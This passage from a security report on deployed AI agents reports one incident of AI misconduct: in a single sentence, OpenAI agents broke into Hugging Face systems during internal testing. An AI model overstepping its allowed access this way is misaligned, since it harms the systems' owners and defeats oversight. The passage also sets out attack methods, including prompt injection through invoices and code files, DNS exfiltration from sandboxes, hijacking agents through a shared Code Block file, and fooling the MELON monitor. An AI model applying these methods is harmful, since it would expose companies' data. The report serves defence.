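1. They deployed an agent with a tool that asked the metadata service for credentials.
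2. When they sent the agent a message, the tool returned the service account's access token.
3. They used the token to list and read the files in every storage bucket in the project. A bucket is a container for files.

An agent with its own identity can normally reach only permissions(agent) ∩ scope(agent), because its tools limit what it can do. Someone who steals its token can bypass those tools and reach everything in permissions(agent). If the pump company's invoice agent ran in a project with these default permissions, a thief with its token could read payroll files in an unrelated bucket, even if the agent's only tool returned a payment date.

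The token also gave access to private Google storage that held parts of the Vertex AI software. Google told the researchers that other controls prevented the account from altering the software that customers run. The token's scopes, which limit the services it can be used with, included Gmail and Google Drive, but the researchers couldn't use those scopes because the account had no permission to open anyone's mail or files.

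Google rewrote its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default account with their own, limited to the permissions the agent needs. Customers have to make that change themselves. Unit 42 describes a demonstration with an agent its own researchers had made malicious, although OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) might suggest that criminals had used the weakness. A real attacker would first need to get code into a working agent, perhaps through a compromised package, or find a tool that would request the metadata address for them.

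Employees with few permissions may also be able to take over these accounts. BeyondMachines' *Google Vertex AI Flaws Allow Low-Privileged Users to Hijack Service Agents* reports that the security company XM Cyber found two ways to do this, and that someone with the "Viewer" role could gain access across the project. Google considers the services to be working as intended, so the pump company should check what its viewers can do rather than rely on the role's name.

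### One edit permission and many agents

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building customer service chatbots and voice assistants. A developer can lay out a conversation in a "playbook" and add Code Blocks, which are short Python programs that run during the conversation. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (7 July 2026) describes how someone with permission to edit one agent's playbook could gain control of other agents in the same project.

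Google ran the Code Blocks of every agent in a project in one shared environment. A single file there handled all of them, and any Code Block could overwrite it. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker had permission to edit one agent and added a Code Block to its playbook.
2. The block downloaded an altered version of the shared file and replaced the original.
3. The attacker restored the playbook, so the agent looked normal in Google's console.
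4. The altered file stayed in place. When another agent used a Code Block, the file could copy the conversation to the attacker or make the agent reply with the attacker's words.

Varonis used the last ability to make an agent ask people to sign in again, then read the passwords they typed. Suppose the pump company let a contractor edit an agent that gave out opening hours. If the invoice agent used Code Blocks in the same project, the contractor could have read its conversations with suppliers without having permission to open it.

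Rogue Agent never required the attacker to deceive a language model, whereas SearchLeak and ForcedLeak did (The Hacker News, 2026). As with the Langflow flaws, better instructions to the model wouldn't have helped.

Two other weaknesses made the attack more useful to an attacker. The shared environment could connect to the internet even when the customer had set up VPC Service Controls, a Google feature meant to stop data from leaving a group of services. It also had a metadata service that gave out tokens for an account belonging to Google, although that account had few permissions. Tenable had found a related problem in Dialogflow, where some tools ran under a service account with broad permissions, so a user who could edit tools could start other cloud programs without permission to run them.

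Varonis reported Rogue Agent in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June. Google told Axios that the problem was "fully mitigated", that it knew of no customer compromise, and that customers didn't need to do anything (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Varonis also knew of no real attacks, but writes that both companies recommend checking old records for suspicious playbook changes.

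That check is worthwhile because Google's logs didn't record the replacement of the shared file. An attack could have left only an ordinary-looking edit to a playbook, so the lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody exploited the flaw than it would be if the logs were good. Varonis sells monitoring for such events. It writes that an attacker could control every agent in a project, but its description of the system suggests that this applied only to agents with Code Blocks.

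### A sandbox that allowed lookups

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a Code Interpreter in Bedrock AgentCore, which lets agents run programs, usually ones the model has just written. The pump company's agent could use it to add up a supplier's invoices. Customers could choose a sandbox mode that AWS described as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026) and Unit 42 separately found that data could still leave the sandbox.

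The sandbox blocked ordinary connections but allowed Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which turn a website's name into a numerical address. A lookup eventually reaches a server chosen by the name's owner. A program in the sandbox could therefore send stolen data to an attacker by putting it in the first part of a name the attacker owned and looking that name up. This worked even though the program couldn't connect to the address it got back. The attacker could also hide commands in the replies to these lookups and so control the program from outside.

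Stealing data this way is slow. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, each lookup carried at most 60 encoded characters, equivalent to 45 bytes of data. A one-kilobyte credential would need about 23 lookups, while a nine-megabyte customer list would need 200,000. The method is best suited to stealing passwords and tokens, which an attacker may then be able to use to access the customer list from elsewhere.

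An attacker would first need to get a harmful program into the sandbox. BeyondTrust put instructions in a spreadsheet that the model read before writing its code. The interpreter also comes with more than 270 third-party packages, any of which could be compromised.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS introduced a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. In the revised text, AWS explained that programs in the sandbox could look up domain names and use Amazon S3, its file storage service. AWS maintained that the service was working as expected and recommended a private network mode for full isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS blocked the method in April. In a test described on the personal blog haitmg.pl, lookups of Google and GitHub failed while lookups of AWS's own addresses worked, which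 is consistent with the April fix.

Unit 42 also found a weakness in how AgentCore gave agents their credentials. Its metadata service returned them in response to a simple web request. If an agent had a flaw that let an outsider make it fetch a web address of their choice, the outsider could have obtained the agent's credentials. A newer version of the service requires a separate session token, which an outsider usually can't get through such a flaw. New agents have used only the newer version since 14 February 2026, but the Code Interpreter still accepts both by default. Customers with older agents have to switch off the old version themselves.

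The amount of data at risk depended on the agent's permissions. AWS's starter toolkit, which sets up an agent with a few commands, created a role with access to much more than that agent. Unit 42 found that an attacker who controlled one agent could use this role to download another agent's container image. The image contained the ID of that other agent's memory, which let the attacker read or change its stored conversations. The role also allowed the agent to start other agents and their code interpreters, which might have additional permissions. BeyondTrust reports that the default role could also read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the account.

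AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. A developer in a hurry may still keep one because it works. Such a role would be dangerous even in a perfect sandbox, because a program could use it to read other agents' data and return that data in the agent's ordinary reply.

AWS later fixed a flaw in its Python toolkit for AgentCore. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) explains that a function for installing packages in the sandbox checked their names against an incomplete blocklist, so a specially written name could get past it. Langflow and Flowise had failed in much the same way.

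### Limiting what a thief can use

For the pump company, the most useful change is to give each agent a service account that can reach only what that agent needs. AWS recommends removing the permissions an agent has not used. This is a reasonable start, but the company should check the result by hand, because a few weeks of records could omit a permission the agent needs only at the end of the year, and could include one that an attacker has used.

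AWS also lets administrators set a permission boundary, which is an upper limit for a role, and a policy for all of the organisation's accounts. In a simple case, an agent's permissions are the overlap of all three:

permissions(agent) = role ∩ boundary ∩ organisation policy

If a developer gives the invoice agent's role access to every bucket but the boundary allows only the payment terms, the agent can open only the payment terms. The organisation's policy can block AI services in accounts that don't need them, so an intruder with an ordinary stolen credential for one of those accounts couldn't switch them on.

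Putting agents in separate projects or accounts would limit what a flaw like Rogue Agent could expose. If the contractor's agent and the invoice agent had been in different projects, they wouldn't have shared an environment. Managing them separately takes more administration, so a small company might separate only the agents that handle payments or personal data.

Private networking shields inference servers and MCP servers from scans like those Pillar recorded. It doesn't stop someone who already has code running inside the agent. Limits on outgoing connections need to cover DNS lookups too.

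Companies should replace keys regularly, but replacing them monthly would not have helped the victim who lost nearly $1 million in eight hours. Temporary credentials limit the loss, unless the thief can keep fetching new ones. Companies should also be able to cancel a key quickly, which requires knowing which agents use it.

A spending alert only helps if it arrives in time for someone to act on it. If charges run at $2,000 a minute, an alert left unread for eight hours until an employee starts work could mean a loss of $960,000. A firm usage limit stops the loss automatically, but it can also stop the real agent, and an outsider could use up the limit by flooding the agent with emails. The pump company might accept that, since suppliers can wait a day for an answer about an invoice. A hospital's agent might need a higher limit and a person on call.

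Prompts and logs need the same protection as the records an agent reads, since they may contain the same bank details. The company can remove these details before storing the log and restrict who can read it. It should also send a copy of the log to a separate account, so that an intruder who takes over the agent's project can't delete the evidence.

Ordinary encryption protects stored files if someone steals a disk or a backup. It gives little protection against a stolen service account, because the storage service decrypts files for any account with permission to read them.

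### Stealing weights

A company that calls a provider's model never receives the weights, so an attacker can't steal them from the company. If it runs its own model on a rented machine, the weights are in the company's storage and the machine's memory. Anyone who controls either can copy them.

If the pump company's tuned model has 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the file is 16 gigabytes. A machine with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it out in just over two minutes, whereas the DNS method from BeyondTrust's demonstration would need about 356 million lookups. A limit on how much data may leave the server can therefore do a lot to protect the weights, even if it's too loose to stop the theft of a password.

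The original model is free to download, so the pump company would mainly lose its tuning. But the tuned model may have memorised parts of the 3,000 supplier emails, and a thief could query it for as long as they liked. A company that has spent millions of dollars training a private model has much more to lose.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Disk encryption and encrypted connections don't protect data while a program is using it. While a model runs, its weights and prompts sit in the machine's memory in readable form. The cloud company's hypervisor, the program that divides the machine among customers, can normally read that memory, and so can an attacker who takes over the hypervisor.

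Confidential computing is meant to stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Some graphics processors also support this, which protects model weights and prompts on their way to the graphics processor and while it uses them.

The customer still needs to know that the remote machine really has this protection and is running the right software. Attestation provides evidence of both before the customer sends anything secret:

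1. The customer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The key service sends the machine a new random number. The processor signs a report with the hash, the number and its security settings, using a key whose certificate comes from the chip's maker.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with the version the customer approved. The random number shows that nobody has reused an old report. If the model will run on a graphics processor, the service needs a report from that chip as well.
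5. If everything matches, the key service sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can read. The machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

People who send prompts can use the same method. Their software checks the report, then encrypts each prompt for that machine, so the cloud company cannot read the prompts it passes on.

Confidential computing protects weights and prompts from a dishonest cloud administrator, from another customer who breaks into the hypervisor, and from anyone who copies the disk. It doesn't make the software inside the machine safe. The attestation report would be correct even if the inference server answered strangers without a password. An agent with a broad service account would still have all its permissions. If the approved program writes prompts to an unprotected log, they can leak from there.

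An attacker with physical access to the server can defeat some of these protections. They could put a small circuit board between the processor and its memory and record the encrypted data passing between them. Some chips always encrypt the same value at the same memory address in the same way, so the recordings show when a value repeats, which may help the attacker work out a secret. The attacker may also be able to write old encrypted data back to memory. In the worst case, the attacker could extract the key that signs attestation reports and use it to make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A customer who checks every report correctly would then still send the weights to the unprotected machine.

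Such an attack requires specialist skill and time with the hardware, so customers still have to trust the data centre's guards and technicians. A model developer that rents space in other companies' data centres may have good reason to pay for confidential computing anyway. The pump company is much more likely to lose data through an open inference server or a service account with too many permissions, and it can fix both without special chips.

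## Which controls still hold when the model is deceived?

Some developers defend agents against prompt injection mainly by training the model to be harder to fool or by adding guardrails, which are filters (often models themselves) meant to recognise harmful inputs or outputs. Others treat the model as untrusted and enforce a policy in ordinary code outside it.

A more robust model needs no extra work from the maker and may resist attacks that nobody thought to write a rule against. A rule outside the model holds however an attacker words an email, but somebody has to write it, and it may block legitimate work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, argues for outside rules. It says that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, but that a company should not rely on them alone.

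### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks that adapt like this. The automated attacks ran in a loop that proposed a text, scored how well it worked and used the score to propose a better one. The study also included a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

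| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark some of the text or repeat the user's task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| A prompt optimised against known attacks | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
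| A separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| A hidden test that the attacker isn't meant to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the other defences address prompt injection. Several had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent of one benchmark's attacks, and the two simple prompting defences let through as few as 1 per cent.

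An attacker can adapt to a defence such as MELON, which runs the agent twice. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, instructions in the tool results probably caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. In their attack, the researchers found texts that told the model to ignore the malicious request whenever it was only writing a summary, so the second run looked harmless.

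Unlike a supplier emailing the pump company, the researchers had plenty of computing power, and some of their attacks received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They also tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the table can't show which defence is best. Five of the fourteen researchers had helped design CaMeL, a defence that works outside the model. But the team published examples of successful attacks, and the human participants found hundreds more. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks that reach an invoice mailbox.

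### What newer models resist

Models have improved since then, although published results vary widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. In three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final reply. Participants succeeded at least once against every model. Their success rate was 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

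The participants could read the conversation before the agent's turn and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Outsiders rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Staff from several of the companies whose models were tested, and from the British and American government AI institutes, helped write the paper.

Anthropic published lower figures for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On a Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The 15-attempt rate was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan is an outside firm, but Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own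 model did best.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2 per cent. The article also reports that OpenAI said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

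### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. A supplier who sent ten emails a day would make 300 attempts in a month. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would still be about 45 per cent.

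However, attempts are rarely independent. Published results for several attempts are lower than the formula predicts:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
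| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

One likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1 per cent, but after 300 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about half of the scenarios, instead of the 95 per cent expected if every scenario had a 1 per cent success rate. Resending the same text may also fail for the same reason as before.

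The formula can also underestimate the risk because it assumes that p stays the same. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise p, as the adaptive attacks did. The company can reduce the attacker's chances by noticing the attempts. It could limit how many emails the agent answers from one sender in a day, or suspend a sender after several suspicious messages.

The agent's tools and surroundings can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, extra safeguards lowered the attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent, which is still too high for a company to rely on those safeguards alone when letting the agent change bank details.

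### A check outside the model

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy before the action runs. When the invoice agent's model outputs a request to send an email, the monitor checks the recipient and contents against the policy, then allows or blocks the request.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls everything that this protection relies on the trusted computing base. It includes the monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the operating system, but not the model. The paper sets out five principles from older work on computer security:

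- **Least privilege:** the agent has only the permissions its task needs.
- **Tamper resistance:** an attacker can't use the agent to change the monitor or its rules.
- **Complete mediation:** every request goes through the monitor, with no way around it.
- **Secure information flow:** data goes only where the policy allows, even when the agent uses a permitted tool.
- **Human weak link:** the design allows for people who approve the wrong request or misconfigure a rule.

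The paper applies these principles to eleven attacks on real products. The last column below gives the principles marked in the paper's own table.

| Product or attack | What the attack did | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made Copilot hide private data in a link | Least privilege, mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made the coding agent publish its files online | Least privilege, information flow |
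| ChatGPT memory | A document planted instructions that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | The coding assistant rewrote its own settings and ran commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that took over the user's account | Mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | The model produced control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Mediation, information flow |
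| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal data onto an attacker's web page | Information flow, human weak link |
| Devin, secrets | The agent sent out keys using its ordinary tools | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor | A work ticket made the assistant leak keys | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | Text in a code file made the assistant leak keys | Least privilege, information flow |
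| AI ClickFix | A web page got an agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

The paper's text differs from its table on three of these attacks. The text adds least privilege to the ChatGPT memory case, and complete mediation and tamper resistance to the Cursor case. For Operator, only the table lists the human weak link. Both list a failure of information flow for all eleven attacks, so the differences don't change the main pattern.

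The choice of cases is a bigger limitation. Ten of the eleven come from the blog Embrace The Red, which is listed among the paper's affiliations. The paper explains in hindsight how better designs could have stopped these attacks, but it doesn't rebuild the products to test this. Its claim that the principles would prevent a large share of attacks therefore rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

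### Sandboxes and egress control

If the invoice agent runs a harmful program, a sandbox can keep that program away from the payroll files. Egress control can stop the program from sending any data it does find to an unapproved server. It limits where a system may send data or open connections, usually by routing all outgoing traffic through a proxy (a program that forwards only permitted requests).

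The Claude Code attack in the table shows how a small gap can defeat such limits. Claude Code required the developer's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for ping, which checks whether another machine responds. Ping looks up the machine's name first, so an attacker could use it to leak a stolen key through DNS, as with AWS's Code Interpreter.

An approved destination can also pass data on to an unapproved one. EchoLeak used a Teams service for this, and SearchLeak used Bing. A company should therefore check what each approved service can do on the agent's behalf and block any function the agent doesn't need.

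In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face systems during internal testing, with no outside attacker directing them. This is a reason to enforce limits on an agent's actions regardless of what causes them.

Egress control can't stop the invoice agent from emailing one supplier's invoice to another, because a firewall can't tell whose invoice an email contains.

### Following a malicious invoice through labels

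Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data and updating them as the agent uses it. A label can record whether the data came from a trusted source and who may read it. In this hypothetical example, a supplier hides a request for a rival's prices in a PDF invoice:

1. The email and invoice arrive. The harness labels their text as untrusted and lists two permitted readers, the sender and the pump company.
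2. The model reads the invoice and asks the finance tool for the rival's invoices. The request is now untrusted too, because untrusted text influenced it. Suppose the policy allows this, since every genuine payment query also starts with an email from outside.
3. The finance tool returns the rival's invoices, which only the rival and the pump company may read.
4. The model writes a reply using both documents. Only someone permitted to read both may read the reply, so the harness takes the overlap: {sender, company} ∩ {rival, company} = {company}.
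5. The model asks to email the reply to the sender. The reference monitor sees that the sender isn't a permitted reader and refuses.

The monitor doesn't have to detect whether the invoice was malicious, so it would also block the email if the rival's prices had been included by mistake. The company would have to label the agent's instructions and payment terms as safe for every supplier, or the monitor would block all replies.

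Labels spread quickly because a model mixes everything it reads. The harness can't determine which document influenced a sentence, so it has to treat all of them as influences. If the invoice agent handled every supplier in one long conversation, soon only the company would be allowed to read its replies. Starting a new conversation for each email avoids this, but memory that carries over between conversations needs labels too.

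The trust label can protect actions as well as data. For example, the policy could block a change to a bank account number if the change depends on untrusted text. But genuine suppliers also send new account numbers by email, so the company needs some way to make exceptions. Security researchers call it endorsement when an authorised person accepts untrusted data for one purpose, and declassification when someone permits a particular release of sensitive data.

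Microsoft has developed FIDES, an information-flow system for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such a system can enforce its rules the same way every time, but its protection depends on correct labels and a suitable policy.

### Who writes the policy?

A phone app usually does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent may receive a new task in every conversation and turn out to need another website or file halfway through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as one of the main obstacles to its own approach. A user might tell the agent not to share sensitive data, but a monitor needs rules that specify which records are sensitive and who counts as an outsider.

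A language model could translate the user's request into a formal policy that, ideally, allows exactly the actions the user meant to allow. Nobody can fully check that it does, because ordinary language is ambiguous and the translating model may make mistakes or follow injected instructions. The paper leaves this as an open research problem.

Each rule also has to be enforced where the information it depends on is available. An operating system can detect that a program opened a connection, but not that the program is about to send one supplier's prices to another. The email tool has that information, so the check belongs there. The company then needs to make sure the agent can't send email any other way.

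The invoice agent is easier to write rules for than a general assistant because it does the same few jobs every day. The developer can write one lasting rule that an email to a supplier may contain only that supplier's records. An assistant that plans travel in the morning and edits contracts in the afternoon would need different rules for each task. Companies can therefore get more from outside checks by giving their agents narrow jobs.

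### CaMeL and its limits

The CaMeL design combines several of these ideas. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that it uses two models. The privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a Python program that specifies which tools to call. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A separate component runs the program, records where each value came from and can check each tool call against a security policy before making it.

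For the invoice agent, the trusted request would have to come from the company, since the email is untrusted. The program might take an invoice number from the email, look up that invoice and send its payment date to the sender. An instruction hidden in the email can't add another tool call, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email.

The attacker can still influence the values the program uses. If the email makes the quarantined model return the rival's invoice number, the program will follow its planned steps but look up the wrong invoice and send the answer to the attacker. The company needs a policy that checks whether the invoice belongs to the sender. CaMeL also can't guarantee that the quarantined model summarises a document accurately.

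*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in performance on those tasks as comparatively modest. The design is less suited to tasks in which an agent needs to follow new instructions it finds along the way, because the program limits what those instructions can change.

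A group of agents can be vulnerable even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data elsewhere, and asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the extra email.

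The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They compared the designs with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo:

| Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

These tests used no security policies, so the results mainly show how well the designs keep attackers from changing the agents' plans. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models. A good benchmark result is limited evidence, since Spotlighting did well on AgentDojo before researchers adapted their attacks to that defense. The better argument for CaMeL is that its planning model never reads the attacker's text. That argument fails if untrusted text reaches the planning model by another route, as it did through the coordinator's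 request.

### Microsoft's checks on tool calls

Pluto Security tested Copilot Studio's built-in defences against injection with text from web responses, connected agents and MCP tool descriptions. Obvious commands produced a visible warning. When Pluto wrote the same request as ordinary product information, the agent put the attacker's web address into its answer as a clickable link, with no warning. Another defence sometimes made the answer vaguer, with no notice to the user or record of the reason. Pluto withheld its exact wording while it discussed the findings with Microsoft.

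A company can add an outside check on tool calls, either from Microsoft Defender or from a service it builds or buys. Microsoft's documentation for administrators, which describes the feature as a preview, explains that Copilot Studio contacts this service whenever the agent is about to use a tool. It sends:

- the user's latest message and recent chat history;
- the results of earlier tool calls;
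- the identities of the agent and the user, and the trigger if there was one;
- the chosen tool, the values the agent wants to pass to it and its reason for choosing it.

The service returns "allow" or "block". In Microsoft's example for developers, an agent is about to email a customer with an unknown address in the blind-copy field, and the service blocks the call. With Defender, the check also covers topics and knowledge sources. Microsoft's Defender researchers describe Defender stopping a malicious invoice email before the agent searches its finance policy. They don't report how many attacks Defender catches or how often it blocks legitimate work.

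When the service blocks a call, the agent stops and tells the user that their message was blocked. Defender also raises an alert. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that if the Microsoft 365 connector is off, the blocking still works but the alert won't appear in the Defender portal. A security team could then miss repeated attempts by the same attacker.

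The service has one second to answer, and Microsoft's documentation is unclear about whether a late answer can stop the agent. The administrator page describes a setting for late answers and errors, which lets the agent continue by default but can block it instead. However, a note on that page and the developer page both say that the agent continues if it receives no decision within a second. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for a competing security service, says that Copilot Studio applies the administrator's setting. The pump company could settle the question by connecting a deliberately slow service to a test agent and checking whether the tool runs.

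A check that allows an action when the check's response is late doesn't provide complete mediation. For the invoice agent, the company should choose to block the action instead, provided the test shows that this setting works. Suppliers might sometimes wait longer for a reply, but an overloaded security service wouldn't leave the finance system unprotected.

The check also doesn't cover agents that use Copilot Studio's older, classic orchestration. CrowdStrike notes that the check runs before a tool call but not after, and that it can't remove one dangerous value while letting the rest of the call continue. The agent also sends its conversations and tool results to the service, which may store them in another country.

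### What low-code and high-code builds allow

| Check | Agent in Copilot Studio | Agent written in code |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call | An outside service can allow or block it | The developer's code can refuse it, change it or wait for approval |
| After a tool returns | The outside service sees the result only at the next tool call | The developer's code can inspect or label the result at once |
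| Rules for particular values | Fixed inputs, or rules in a checking service the company builds | Rules inside each tool |
| Outgoing connections | Data and connector policies | Firewalls and proxies, if the company controls the network |
| Labels or separate planning models | The maker can't add them to Microsoft's agent loop | Possible if the developer writes the loop |

A Foundry developer would need a hosted agent, rather than Microsoft's managed harness, to build something like CaMeL, but she can put strict rules inside her tools with either.

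A company that uses low-code tools can build its own checking service that applies a fixed rule to each call, instead of relying on a model to judge it. For example, the rule could allow the invoice agent to email only the address in the supplier's record. The supervisor in accounts couldn't write this herself, but the IT department could write it once and apply it to other agents in the same environment.

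For coding assistants on developers' laptops, Microsoft offers a preview of similar protection in Defender for Endpoint. It uses hooks in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI to scan the user's prompt, each tool call and each tool's result. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode, which only records suspected attacks, so customers have to switch to block mode to stop them. Even then, it is a guardrail, because it can only block injections that Defender recognises.

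Code-based platforms can also keep credentials away from the model. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their own open-source platform, which runs MCP servers in separate containers from the agent and normally gives passwords only to the server that needs them. Each running agent has its own identity and can reach only the services an administrator has permitted. But a deceived model can still send the MCP server a request that misuses a password. *Agyn* reports no tests against attackers.

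### When a person has to approve

Human approval is useful when rules can't distinguish a genuine request from a malicious one, for example when an agent is asked to change a supplier's bank account. It works only if the person understands the request and has time to check it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises against asking users to confirm every web page an agent opens, because they may lack the expertise or patience to judge each one.

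Suppose the invoice agent sends 100 replies a day and one in 2,000 is malicious. A supervisor who approved each reply would see a malicious one about every 20 working days, and would probably stop reading them closely. Labels can reduce the number of approval requests, because the system would ask her only when untrusted text would affect a sensitive action. The paper cites recent work that reduced requests this way while agents still completed their tasks.

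The approval screen should take its information from the tool call, because an attacker may be able to influence a summary written by the agent. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successful attacks usually left no trace in the agent's reply. In IBM's tests, the owner who started the coding assistant couldn't see the attacker's instructions. For a bank account change, the supervisor should see the supplier's name, the old number, the new number and the email that requested the change.

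Users can also switch approval off. The attack on Cursor worked only after a developer had disabled confirmation for the ticket system or turned on automatic running. The pump company's finance system should therefore require the approval itself, so that neither the agent nor its maker can remove it. Before approving, the supervisor should phone the supplier on the number already in the company's records, because a number in the email may be the attacker's.

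## How does securing a deployed agent differ from securing traditional software?

The pump company's IT department tests each release of its other software, installs security fixes, watches the logs and knows whom to call when something breaks. It can treat much of the invoice agent the same way, because the finance tool, the mail connection and the server are ordinary programs. The model is different because it may answer the same email differently on Monday and Tuesday, and an outsider can steer it with text.

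| | Carries over unchanged | Needs adapting | No settled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Exact rules for each tool and account | Plain-language instructions, backed by rules outside the model | How to list everything the agent must not do |
| Input handling | Checks on numbers, dates and file types | Treating every email and tool result as a possible instruction | How to make a model reliably ignore instructions in data |
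| Testing | Tests of tools and permissions | Repeated trials, and testers who try to deceive the model | How to put a limit on the success of an attacker who adapts |
| Patching | Updates to builders, frameworks and packages | New trials after any fix to a model | How to remove prompt injection for good |
| Version changes | Source control and gradual releases | One record of the model, harness, instructions and tool descriptions | How to go back to a model that its provider has retired |
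| Monitoring | Sign-in, network and server logs | Records of what the model read and which tools it requested | How to recognise a permitted action that an attacker caused |
| Incident response | Cancelling credentials and isolating machines | Clearing injected text out of mailboxes and memory | How to undo actions that have reached other people |
| Responsibility | A named owner, and vendors who fix their own flaws | Someone who formally accepts the remaining risk | Who pays when only the model's reading of an email went wrong |

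### Old weaknesses and a new one

Eykholt and colleagues, who tested two commercial agent products for IBM Research, write that many agent vulnerabilities are of kinds already known from earlier computer systems. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), appears to argue the opposite in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, the old attack through database commands typed into website forms, although he has noticed that many web security specialists assume the two are much the same.

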